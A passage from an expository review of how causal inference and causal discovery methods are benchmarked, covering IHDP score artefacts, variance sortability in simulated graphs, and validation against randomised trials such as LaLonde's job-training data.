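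When Machlanski and colleagues instead picked settings by scores that a researcher could calculate without knowing the true effects, the results were much worse. The usual score of this kind is the error in predicting recorded outcomes. They illustrate its weakness with an invented example in which the outcomes with and without treatment both follow a wave, but much of the treated data is missing. One model fits the recorded outcomes best but misses the wave in the treated group, so its estimated effects are badly wrong. Another gets both curves wrong in the same way, so the mistakes cancel and it has the smallest error on the effects. A third follows both waves closely but comes first on neither score, so it would be rejected whether models were chosen by their fit to the recorded outcomes or by PEHE.

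*RealCause* had compared more than 1,500 estimators on its own simulated data and concluded, more optimistically, that it is rational to choose hyperparameters by how well the estimators predict recorded outcomes. The two findings are compatible, because this rule can be better than guessing and still perform far worse than the oracle.

The oracle results somewhat overstate performance, because picking the best of many settings on the test data partly selects for luck. They still cast doubt on small differences in published IHDP scores. Machlanski and colleagues point out that someone developing a new method can hardly avoid checking its PEHE on the benchmark, since a poor score could prevent publication. Information about the true effects then leaks into the method's design, even if the program never receives them.

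The choice of score can matter as much as the tuning. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared methods on 112 semi-synthetic datasets, 100 of them from IHDP, and on five real ones. On IHDP, DragonNet, a successor of TARNet, had the lowest error on individual effects. But a combination of linear models did best at picking out the fifth of children with the most to gain, judged by comparing treated and untreated outcomes within that fifth. Researchers can calculate this second score from real data.

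Different methods led on the semi-synthetic data and the real data, even when Panagopoulos used the same scores for both. He concludes that the rankings do not transfer. However, the scores available for real data are noisy. Three of them were meant to measure how well a method picks people for treatment, but they agreed only modestly with one another. Noise in the real-data rankings may therefore explain some of the apparent failure to transfer.

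His closest comparison used two versions of advertising records from the company Criteo, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes for the same people with the same treatments. A T-learner built from boosted trees came first on the simulated version and an X-learner built from the same trees came first on the real one, though several methods did well on both. The change in order could come from the scoring rather than the simulated outcomes, because he scored the simulated version against the true effects and the real version with the noisier substitutes.

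### What Poinsot and colleagues would change

Poinsot and colleagues consider synthetic tests indispensable but think researchers have used them badly. They accept that a small change in the simulated outcomes can reverse a ranking, and argue that only a simulation could have revealed this, because only there can a researcher change one property and keep everything else the same.

They set out four principles for researchers: accept that precise conclusions require synthetic data, state every choice that went into the data, test methods both where their assumptions hold and where they fail, and share standard tools for doing this. They consider bias in a test acceptable as long as people know about it. For example, a benchmark that favours direct methods is useful for learning when those methods work.

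The second principle requires a description of five things. For IHDP it might look like this.

| What to describe | IHDP |
|---|---|
| Causal models | Exponential untreated outcome and straight treated outcome, both based on one weighted sum |
| Question asked | The effect on each child |
| Data supplied | 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 covariates |
| How the generator makes a case | Draw the weights, set the average effect on the treated to 4, simulate the outcomes |
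| What mixture of cases results | Standard deviation of the effect anywhere from 0.04 to 51.51 |

The first four rows follow from the recipe. Filling in the last requires running the generator and measuring its output, and Poinsot and colleagues say that researchers too often omit this information. With that row, users would also have had a reason not to rely on a simple average. Anyone who trains language models as test cases for interpretability needs the same information, since a training recipe can also favour one tool over another.

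A benchmark with an average effect of zero also favours methods that tend to predict no effect. To avoid this, *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) runs its case studies with average effects of −2, 0 and 2.

For the third principle, Poinsot and colleagues tested CausalNF, a neural method that predicts what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Its theory assumes that the rules producing the data are smooth and reversible. They broke this assumption in several ways in one simulation, and the errors did not rise significantly. Then they gave the method a problem that no amount of data can solve. A variable $x_2$ equals a hidden quantity $u$ when $x_1$ is positive. When $x_1$ is negative, $x_2$ is $u-1$ in one world and $-u$ in the other. If $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both worlds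 produce the same distribution of records. But if an individual has negative $x_1$ and $x_2=-0.3$, then had $x_1$ been positive, $x_2$ would have been 0.7 in the first world and 0.3 in the second.

CausalNF's error was 0.16 in the first world and 0.58 in the second. It consistently learned the first rule, although nothing in the data favoured that rule. Theory already implied that the method couldn't distinguish the worlds, but not that it would learn the same rule each time. A tester who had simulated only the first world would have reported a small error and had no reason to suspect a problem.

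Poinsot and colleagues were also sceptical of simulators fitted to real data, which seem to avoid the arbitrary equations of IHDP. RealCause trains one network to predict who gets treated and others to predict the outcome with and without treatment, then draws new treatments and outcomes from these networks. Its outcome networks have the same two-headed structure as TARNet, because a simpler design tended to underestimate the treatment effect. Curth and colleagues expect benchmarks made this way to favour methods that resemble the generator, which for RealCause would mean TARNet and its successors.

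Poinsot and colleagues also used IHDP to measure RealCause's errors in the average effect. The RealCause paper had reported an error of 0.17 on one version of the data. Poinsot and colleagues repeated the fit on that version with 20 *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other chance steps in training. The error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. They then fitted all 100 versions with 20 seeds each. The average error was below 0.6 in most versions, but it was 6.2 in the worst, where the true average effect was −0.6. The six largest errors all came from versions whose true average effect was negative or above 6, so RealCause was least accurate on the same extreme versions that distort the scores on IHDP.

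RealCause calculates the true effects from its own networks, so a method's score is still correct for the simulated data despite these errors. But the errors weaken the claim that the test resembles the real problem, which is the reason for preferring RealCause to a handwritten formula. Poinsot and colleagues add that the ranking of methods is unstable, so the best method under one seed may be among the worst under another.

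RealCause comes with statistical checks that compare the simulated treatments and outcomes with the originals, which a user could use to discard bad fits. Poinsot and colleagues compared the error of the fits that passed with that of the full set, separately for each of the 100 versions. The difference was statistically significant in only one version, and chance alone would produce about five at the threshold they used.

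## Simulated causal graphs that could be solved by sorting variances

Entrants in the competitions described so far knew the cause and had to estimate the size of its effect. *Causal discovery* is the task of working out which variables cause which. A method takes a table of data, such as the levels of 11 proteins in several hundred cells, and returns a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Researchers seldom know the true graph of a real system, so they mostly test these methods on simulated data. In many of the usual simulations, just sorting the variables by their variance recovers much of the graph.

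### Why effects vary more than their causes

Suppose $X$ has variance 1 and causes $Y$, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $Y$ has variance 2. Someone who assumes that the variable with the larger variance is the effect will get the direction right without any causal reasoning. If instead $Y=wX+N$, where $N$ is the noise, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(N),$$

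so the effect always has the larger variance when $w$ is above 1 or below −1, and often does otherwise. A common recipe draws the size of $w$ evenly between 0.5 and 2, which puts it above 1 two-thirds of the time. With typical noise levels, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, put the chance that an effect has the larger variance at over 93 per cent when its cause has no causes of its own.

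They defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. At 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. At 0.5 it is no better than guessing, and at 0 it gives the order backwards.

A chain in which $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, with noise of variance 1 at each step, has three directed paths: $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $A$ to $C$ through $B$.

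| Version of the chain | Variances of A, B, C | Paths with rising variance | Varsortability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights 1 | 1, 2, 3 | All three | 1 |
| Second weight 0.5 | 1, 2, 1.5 | A to B, A to C | 2/3 |
| Both weights 1, A in units a tenth the size | 100, 2, 3 | B to C | 1/3 |
| Both weights 1, all variables rescaled to variance 1 | 1, 1, 1 | None (three ties) | 1/2 |

The last two rows describe the same causal system as the first and differ only in the units.

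The leak matters because a method often shouldn't be able to find the direction. The chain and its reverse, in which $C$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $A$, both imply that $A$ and $C$ are independent once $B$ is accounted for. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. If the relationships are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, a method cannot distinguish equivalent graphs from the data without a further assumption, such as equal noise variance in every variable.

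### The team that won by leaving the data alone

A 2019 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference revealed the pattern. The organisers supplied time series based on climate models, with known causal links, and entrants had to say which series affected which (Runge, Tibau and colleagues, 2020, *The Causality for Climate Competition*). The competition had 34 categories and scored entries by *AUC*, the chance that a method ranks a true link above a pair with no link.

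Six statisticians from Copenhagen won the Causality 4 Climate competition with an average score of 0.917. *Recent MPI graduate and his team win Causality 4 Climate NeurIPS competition* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2020) reports that the next two teams scored 0.722 and 0.676. In *Causal structure learning from time series* (2020), Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues describe their four short programs. Each regressed the present values of the series on past values, and the team ranked possible links by the size of the regression coefficients. A more usual approach is to divide each coefficient by its standard error, which gives the T-statistic behind a p-value. The team's accuracy dropped considerably when they ranked links by T-statistics, and also when they rescaled the variables to the same variance before running the regressions.

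The two-variable example shows why. Regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a coefficient of 1, while regressing $X$ on $Y$ gives 0.5, so the larger coefficient points from cause to effect. After both variables are rescaled to variance 1, the coefficient is about 0.71 in either direction. Weichwald and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated systems of 50 variables. Raw coefficients did better than T-statistics when variances increased along the causal order, they did about equally well when variances were equal, and T-statistics did better when variances decreased.

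The team acknowledged that the competition might contain an "undesired artefact", but thought it more useful to ask when such a pattern would be genuine. They gave the example of sea-level pressure recorded in the same units at several locations. They did not advise researchers in general to stop rescaling.

Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, later measured varsortability in the competition's data. It averaged about 0.9 in the climate datasets and 0.8 in the weather ones, but only 0.56 to 0.66 in the sets built from standard autoregressive equations, and 0.21 in a set built from a logistic model. Rising variance is therefore a good explanation for the team's success in only some categories. The sponsor, AWS, reports that another team used a method inspired by chaos theory to do well on the chaotic datasets, which probably included the logistic ones.

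The competition also let teams tune their methods by watching their results, which the 2016 organisers had ruled out. AWS counted 146 methods and more than 6,500 submitted results, and the winners watched their results closely as they tried variations. Other teams could do the same, so tuning hardly explains the size of the winners' lead, but it let every team find what worked on these datasets without knowing why.

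### A baseline that only sorts

Weichwald, with Reisach and Seiler, then asked whether the same pattern explained some surprisingly good published results. Their main examples were NOTEARS, from 2018, and its successor GOLEM. NOTEARS searches for the graph without loops whose linear equations leave the smallest total squared error. In the two-variable example, the correct graph's total is the variance of $X$ plus the variance of the noise in $Y$, or $1+1=2$. The reversed graph's total is $2+0.5=2.5$, so NOTEARS picks the right direction. If $X$ is recorded in units a tenth the size, the totals become 101 and 52, and NOTEARS picks the wrong direction. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1, the totals are equal.

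Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple program, *sortnregress*, that sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, with a penalty that removes weak links. They compared it with published methods on simulated graphs of up to 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every linear setting, and *sortnregress* matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

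After every variable was rescaled to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, as did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable. Sorting by variance did no better than running the same regressions with the variables in a random order. Rescaling did not affect methods that ignore scale, such as PC, an older algorithm that tests which variables are unrelated once others are accounted for.

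On real measurements of the 11 proteins, for which biologists have a consensus graph, varsortability was 0.57. No method stood out, and most did about as well as random ordering or a graph with no arrows. This is one small dataset, and the consensus graph may contain mistakes, but the results give no sign that the large advantage seen in simulations carries over to real data.

In a 2024 reply summarised by Lohse and Wahl, Ng and colleagues argued that NOTEARS should not be expected to do well on rescaled data, because it assumes equal noise in every variable and rescaling breaks that assumption. They also gave examples in which methods of this type do badly despite high varsortability. The reply is a fair correction to any claim that NOTEARS merely sorts by variance. It is a weaker defence of the benchmark results, because sorting by variance also matched NOTEARS where the noise levels were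 unequal and the method's assumption already failed.

### Patterns that survive rescaling

Rescaling removes the differences in variance but leaves a pattern in the correlations. In the chain with both weights 1, the correlation is 0.71 between $A$ and $B$ and 0.82 between $B$ and $C$. Correlations tend to rise along the chain because the signal accumulates while the noise added at each step stays the same size. Reisach and colleagues tried a rule that picks the direction in which correlations rise. It was right for 73 per cent of rescaled chains with three variables and 97 per cent of those with ten, although the two directions are Markov equivalent.

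*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea from chains to other graphs. It sorts variables by $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that can be predicted from all the other variables. In the three-variable chain, these shares are 0.50 for $A$, 0.75 for $B$ and 0.67 for $C$, whatever the units. Two of the three paths run from a lower $R^2$ to a higher one, so *R²-sortability* is 2/3.

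They tested a program that sorts by $R^2$ on rescaled data from 1,000 simulated systems of 20 variables. On *scale-free* graphs, in which a few variables have many links, it beat both PC and FGES, another established method, at all but the lowest levels of $R^2$-sortability. On more evenly connected random graphs, it was competitive only when $R^2$-sortability was near 1. The protein data had an $R^2$-sortability of 0.82, but none of the methods did particularly well on it, and PC did best.

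Several researchers have tried to build simulators without these patterns. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) tested four of these simulators in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*.

| Repair | Pattern that remains |
|---|---|
| Scale each variable as if its causes were independent | Variance and R² both tend to fall along the causal order |
| Make causes and noise contribute equally to each variable | No variance pattern, but R² falls as strongly as it used to rise |
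| Rescale each variable before generating the next | No variance pattern, but R² falls in dense graphs |
| Draw the joint distribution evenly, then find equations for it | Variance falls strongly |

A pattern that falls along the causal order reveals that order as much as a rising one, because a program can sort in reverse. Herman and colleagues propose their own generator, in which coefficients and noise can take any relative size and do not depend on a variable's position in the graph. They argue that real data should show a mild falling tendency, so they don't aim for an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5.

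### Whether real data can be sorted

Herman and colleagues, including Jakob Runge, who had organised the competition, also consider rising variance unphysical and therefore doubt the Copenhagen team's advice about large coefficients. The few measurements on real systems don't support a general rule that variance rises along the causal order, or that it carries no information about that order. Lohse and Wahl studied two systems whose causal links are known. In river networks, where water flows one way, variance fell along the causal order and varsortability was near 0. In the Causal Chamber, a laboratory device whose builders control what affects what, varsortability was near 1. They conclude that it may be premature to discard scale as arbitrary. But sorting the river data from lowest to highest variance, as is usual, would have got the order almost entirely backwards, so scale is useful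 only to someone who already knows whether variance rises or falls along the causal order.

Graphs can also be sortable because of their shape. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) introduces a measure of this, rel-sortability, and reports values from 0.50 for the protein graph to 0.96 for a full production line. Removing this sortability from every simulated graph could make a test less like some real problems.

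### A leak or a convenient assumption

The IHDP outcome equations favoured methods that subtract two estimated curves, but those methods still had to learn the curves from the data, so their scores measured the intended skill on a problem that happened to suit them. Sorting variables by variance scored well without that skill. One way to tell these two failures apart is to change the suspected feature while keeping the right answer the same. Changing the variables' units does not change the causal graph, so a method that then returns a different graph was relying on the units. When Curth and colleagues changed an IHDP equation, they also changed the true effects, which gave the methods a different problem.

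Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, describe a case of the second kind. They tested FLOP, a method designed to find only a set of Markov-equivalent graphs, by having it pick one graph from the set at random. On random graphs of 50 variables these sets are usually small, so picking at random did little harm, and FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, a method designed to find the exact graph, even though DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. On chains of 50 variables the set contains 50 graphs, and DirectLiNGAM won. FLOP worked as designed in both tests, but the choice of random graphs made it easy to pick the exact graph from the set.

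The line between an artefact and a legitimate assumption is not always this clear. Equal noise is an assumption backed by a theorem, and a researcher might defend it for pressure readings from similar stations, but hardly for a table that mixes income, age and blood pressure. R²-sortability is even harder to classify, because a tester can remove it only by changing the equations, which may disadvantage other methods. Kugler and colleagues write that "eliminating one artifact installs another". They think the user's purpose for the graph determines whether sortability is an artefact or a legitimate assumption, and they want testers to state it as an assumption.

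A tester can measure how much of a score a suspected artefact accounts for by running a baseline that uses only that artefact. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for time series, does this with two programs that are identical except that one orders the variables by variance and the other at random. On the toolkit's raw linear data, the variance sorter scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means every link is right, while DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS, scored 0.99. Sorting could account for all but 0.06 of the DYNOTEARS score, so that score is weaker evidence of causal discovery than it would seem without the baseline.

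A method could match the baseline by finding the same links without using the artefact. It could also beat the baseline and still use the artefact. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports that its method, GLIDE, beat a variance sorter in three of four tests on graphs of 500 variables, and concludes that GLIDE's performance is relatively independent of sortability. The result shows that GLIDE does more than sort, but it could still rely partly on the variances. Rerunning GLIDE on the same data after rescaling the variables would show how much.

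Each baseline also detects only the artefact it was designed to exploit. On rescaled data, the variance sorter performs at chance, which would seem to show that the benchmark is free of artefacts, but the $R^2$ sorter can still beat established methods. Reisach and colleagues recommended in 2023 that, when testers cannot remove such a pattern, benchmarks report results separately for different levels of R²-sortability. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) does this with data built on Herman and colleagues' principles, so readers can see whether the method's score depends on R²-sortability.

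## Testing causal methods against randomised experiments

The flaws in IHDP and in the simulated graphs came from equations that researchers had written. The outcomes of a randomised experiment are measured, so researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether a causal method recovers an experiment's result from non-experimental data. Economists began doing this in the 1980s with data from a job-training programme, and they still argue about that dataset.

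### A trial with its control group removed

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave work experience to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as women on welfare, former offenders and school dropouts. Its operators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, compared the two groups and estimated that the programme raised men's annual earnings by $886 in 1982 dollars. He then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). An economist evaluating a programme without a control group would have used data like these.

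In 1975, before the training, the trainees earned about $3,000, while the men surveyed in the CPS earned about $14,000 and those in the PSID about $19,000. Because of these gaps, LaLonde also tried narrower comparison groups. The table gives his estimates for men, using three of the methods he tested.

| Comparison group | Adjusting for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for all recorded variables |
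|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's own controls | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, not working when surveyed | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
| CPS | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, unemployed and poor | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

All three methods work with the trial's own controls. When surveyed men replace those controls, the estimates range from a loss of $8,067 to a gain of $1,714, and which method comes closest to the trial's estimate of $886 depends on the comparison group. Difference-in-differences comes closest with either full survey, while adjusting for all recorded variables comes closest with either narrow group.

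The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance, because the benchmark is an estimate with a standard error of $476. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −$47 to $1,819, and six of the twelve survey-based estimates fall inside it.

LaLonde also asked whether an economist without the experiment could have spotted the bad estimates. One check is to compare the two groups' earnings before the training, when a good adjustment should leave no gap. Two results for women, whose benchmark was $851, show that this check can reject a good estimate and pass a bad one. With one group of surveyed women on welfare, a method gave $870, $19 above the benchmark. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings, so a careful economist would have rejected the estimate. A narrower group of 118 women closely resembled the trainees in background and earlier earnings. It passed the check,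 and the estimates barely changed between methods, but they were about $2,100 too high.

### What matching could and could not repair

Dehejia and Wahba (1998), in *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies*, reported that propensity scores could recover the effect measured in the trial from LaLonde's data. They matched each trainee with surveyed men who had similar scores and discarded the rest, most of whom resembled no trainee. A man's score was his estimated chance of being a trainee rather than a survey respondent.

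*Propensity Score-Matching Methods for Nonexperimental Causal Studies* also restricted the trial sample to men whose 1974 earnings were available, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls. People often sign up for training after an unusually bad year, so one year of earlier earnings can mislead. The experimental gain in this smaller sample was $1,794, and the matched estimates came close to it.

Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that propensity score estimates were highly sensitive to the variables in the score and to the choice of sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that researchers need to specify the score separately for different groups. That is reasonable advice, but a researcher without an experiment has to choose a specification without knowing which one gives the right answer.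 They can check whether the specification makes the recorded variables similar in the treated and comparison groups, but they can't check this for unrecorded variables.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data on the 185 trainees using regression, matching, weighting and several machine-learning methods. With the CPS men as the comparison group, every estimate of the effect on earnings was positive, and several were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

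They then improved overlap by dropping trainees and surveyed men who had no close counterparts. The methods now agreed much more closely. With the CPS men, the estimates centred on $1,911, the experimental benchmark for the remaining trainees. With the PSID men, the estimates all showed a loss, while the experimental benchmark was a gain of $306. The PSID estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for this difference, but the methods' agreement clearly did not show that they were right.

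The average effect was nearly right only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled across individual trainees. With the full CPS sample, estimated effects for individuals ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. The same kind of method applied to the experimental data gave a range of −$236 to $3,817.

Imbens and Xu also ran a *placebo test*, in which they estimated the effect of the training on 1975 earnings, which should be zero because the training came later. With the trial's own controls the estimates were near zero, but with the surveyed men every method gave a large negative estimate, even after the improvement in overlap. This removes a reason to trust the estimates near $1,794, though it does not prove that they were accurate only by chance, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test cannot. When Imbens and Xu applied the same modern methods to LaLonde's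 original sample of men, most of the estimates were negative. They concluded that the combination of the 185 trainees and the CPS men was an outlier, and that its success may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

The main finding is that the choice of method mattered less once the treated and comparison groups overlapped. Much of the difference between good and bad estimates then came from the comparison group used. The experimental benchmark also varied. One trial has produced benchmarks of $886, $1,794, $1,911 and $306 for men, depending on which men the researchers kept in the sample, so two papers that both claim to recover "the experimental result" may have been aiming at different numbers.

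### Other experiments paired with ordinary data

LaLonde's trainees and surveyed men came from different populations. Shadish, Clark and Steiner avoided this problem in a 2008 study by randomly splitting people into two groups. People in the first group were randomly assigned a treatment, while those in the second chose their own. Because both groups came from the same population, they differed only in how people got their treatment. Researchers can therefore test whether a method that adjusts for the reasons behind people's choices, applied to the second group, recovers the result from the first. Such studies need volunteers and treatments harmless enough to let people choose, which limits them to the kind of unusual setting that worried the 2016 organisers.

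Medical researchers have made many more comparisons by using existing records to emulate published trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE consortium emulated 32 trials using American insurance claims from two commercial databases and Medicare. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the consortium chose trials that were relevant to regulators and had a main outcome, treatments and entry criteria that it could measure in claims. Where possible, it ran each emulation in more than one database and pooled the estimates.

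An emulation can fail to match its trial because it answers a slightly different question. For instance, insurance records contain no placebo, so emulating a placebo-controlled trial requires a substitute, such as patients who take another drug. The follow-up analysis attributes variation in the consortium's results to design differences of this general kind, which suggests that a close emulation is better evidence about a method than a loose one. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only 31 of the trials, and the researchers looked for explanations after they knew which results disagreed.

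Agreement rates also depend on what counts as agreement. For this reason, *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* applies a different criterion to the same 32 pairs. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a wider review of emulations, reports 69 per cent *estimate agreement*, which requires the emulation's estimate to fall inside the trial's 95 per cent interval. It reports 79 per cent *standardised difference agreement*, which requires the difference between the two estimates to be small enough for chance to explain.

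Suppose a trial finds that a drug prevents 5 strokes per thousand patients and an emulation finds 2.5, each with a standard error of 1. The trial's interval runs from about 3 to 7, which excludes the emulation's estimate, so the pair fails the first standard. But the difference between the estimates, also 2.5, has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so the pair passes the second standard. The second standard is always easier to pass because it allows for error in both studies. Two small, imprecise studies can pass it even when their estimates are far apart.

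Observational studies and randomised trials can agree closely on average but disagree seriously about particular drugs. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combines 29 reviews and finds no significant difference on average between the two. The median ratio of their relative effects was 0.92. But 43 per cent of the comparisons met the paper's definition of an extreme difference, and in 18 per cent the difference was statistically significant and the two estimates pointed in opposite directions.

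The review of emulations also describes an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials. These studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, with a ratio of 1.31 for mortality. The researchers who ran them could not have adjusted their analyses to match the trial results, whereas someone emulating a published trial could do so unintentionally. The earlier studies may also have had weaker designs, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the trial results. It still supports the proposal by Karavani and colleagues to score entrants on trials whose results are not yet available.

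Comparing one emulation with one trial gives no information about the ranking of estimation methods unless researchers run several methods on the same records.

### Making a biased sample from a fair trial

*How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2020) describes a way to test many methods on one trial without a second source of data. The tester picks a characteristic that predicts the outcome, such as earlier marks, and invents a rule that links it to treatment. For each participant, the tester tosses a coin weighted by that rule, keeps the record if the coin lands on the treatment the person received, and otherwise discards it. In the records that are kept, treatment depends on earlier marks, as it might in non-experimental data, but the outcomes are real and the full trial supplies the benchmark. When the trial's two groups are equal in size,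 about half the records are kept, however strong the bias.

*RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (Keith, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that this procedure can damage the benchmark when the groups are unequal. Suppose 2,000 pupils enter a lottery for a tutoring course and 30 per cent win a place. Half of the 2,000 have low earlier marks. The course adds 8 marks for these pupils and 4 for the others, so the average effect is 6. The tester wants to imitate a school where pupils with low earlier marks have an 80 per cent chance of tutoring and the others have a 20 per cent chance.

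| | Low marks, tutored | Low marks, not tutored | High marks, tutored | High marks, not tutored | Share with low marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 50% |
| Weighted coin | 240 | 140 | 60 | 560 | 38% |
| Rejection sampling | 300 | 75 | 75 | 300 | 50% |

The weighted coin keeps 80 per cent of the tutored pupils with low marks and 20 per cent of the untutored ones, and does the reverse for pupils with high marks. Because most pupils were untutored, the sample loses more pupils with low marks than with high marks. The average effect among those who remain is

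$$0.38\times8+0.62\times4=5.52.$$

A perfect method would report 5.52, and the tester would record an error of 0.48. More data would not remove this error, because the sample does not show that the full trial had more pupils with low marks.

Keith and colleagues fix this with *rejection sampling*. If $P(Z)$ is the share of the trial that received treatment $Z$, and $P^*(Z\mid X)$ is the chance the tester wants for people with characteristics $X$, the tester keeps each record with probability

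$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{P^*(Z\mid X)}{P(Z)},$$

where $M$ is the largest value the second fraction takes. In the example, $M$ is $0.8/0.3$, so the tester keeps every tutored pupil with low marks and about one in nine of the untutored ones. The sample is smaller but has the original mix of pupils, and its average effect is 6 again.

They checked this on simulated trials, using an analysis that had the right variables and equation. In a trial that treated 30 per cent of participants, the weighted coin produced an average error of 0.222, and none of the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect. Rejection sampling reduced the error to 0.009 and raised coverage to 97 per cent. In a trial that treated half its participants, the case Gentzel and colleagues had mainly considered, the two procedures did about equally well.

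Even a correct sampling rule can leave too little to measure. Keith and colleagues applied their rule to an experiment on an academic search engine, which had randomly swapped the order of two buttons and recorded whether visitors clicked one of them. They sampled from 4,379 visits to physics and medicine papers so that the button order depended on the paper's field. They then gave the methods only the words of each title and abstract, from which a good method could infer the field.

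With no adjustment, the average error was 21 per cent of the true effect. Adjusting for the field itself, the best possible adjustment, still gave an error of 12 per cent because the samples were small. Two methods built on boosted trees had errors of 13 and 14 per cent, so the test could hardly distinguish them from each other or from the best possible adjustment. It could still identify some bad methods, such as a linear model of the outcome, which had an error of 146 per cent.

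Testers also need trials with enough background variables that predict the outcome. Keith and colleagues report that many public trial datasets have only one or two, and adjusting for so few is easy. Poinsot and colleagues warn that the tester's choice of sampling rule can bias the comparison, as the choice of outcome equations does in a simulation.

### Whether a rank in simulation carries over

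Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets. Ten had real covariates and simulated outcomes, five from the 2016 competition and five from an IBM benchmark. The other 27 came from randomised trials, scientific simulators, and computer systems that could run the same job under both treatment settings.

The methods differed far more on the ten datasets with simulated outcomes than on the rest. On the trials, most methods performed about equally well, including BART, causal forests, a neural network and ordinary outcome regression, though propensity score matching gave the most variable estimates. If that is typical, the large gaps between methods in the 2016 competition would mostly disappear on real outcomes.

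Gentzel and colleagues suspected that the simulated outcomes were more complicated than real ones. That would fit the 2016 organisers' decision to discard most of the simple settings. But the trials also had a simpler selection rule, since a single covariate determined the chance of treatment. When the researchers used two covariates, the methods still performed similarly. The competition's treatment functions could involve many more, so the simpler selection rule remains a possible explanation. Some covariates may also have been so weakly related to the outcome that there was little bias to remove.

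*Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) is the most direct test of whether ranks transfer. It examines the advice that researchers should build a simulation from their own data and use the method that does best in it. Ranks should transfer better from such a simulation than from a general competition, because the simulation imitates the dataset on which the researcher will use the method.

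The study tested two kinds of simulation. A *placebo simulation* takes only untreated people, labels some of them as treated in a realistic pattern, and checks whether each method finds the true effect of zero. A *structured simulation* fits equations to the variables in the data and uses them to generate simulated people with a known treatment effect.

To find out how the methods really ranked, they used the job-training data. They treated 185 trainees and 7,660 CPS men as the population and drew 1,000 samples from it, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 comparison men. They ran seven methods on every sample and measured the errors against the experimental estimate of $1,794. Then they built both kinds of simulation from each sample and compared the resulting ranks with the real ones. They also ranked the methods with a bootstrap, as a simpler alternative to the simulations.

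They measured the match between the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of methods ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Real data and quantity ranked | Placebo simulation | Structured simulation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, bias | −0.21 | −0.37 | 0.02 |
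| Trainees, RMSE | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Trial controls in place of trainees, bias | −0.27 | −0.47 | 0.32 |
| Trial controls in place of trainees, RMSE | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Ignorability guaranteed, bias | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| Ignorability guaranteed, RMSE | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The first two rows use the trainees. The simulations ordered only about a third of the 21 pairs of methods correctly by bias, while random guessing would average half. Choosing the method with the least bias in the placebo simulation led to about $500 more bias than the best method. Choosing by the structured simulation led to about $600 more, and choosing at random to only about $190 more.

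The simulations did much better on RMSE. With only 100 trainees in each sample, most of the error came from random variation between samples, which the simulations reproduced fairly well. The bootstrap did even better and requires fewer decisions. Random variation shrinks as a study grows, but bias from a poor model does not, so the simulations may be least useful for choosing a method in a large study.

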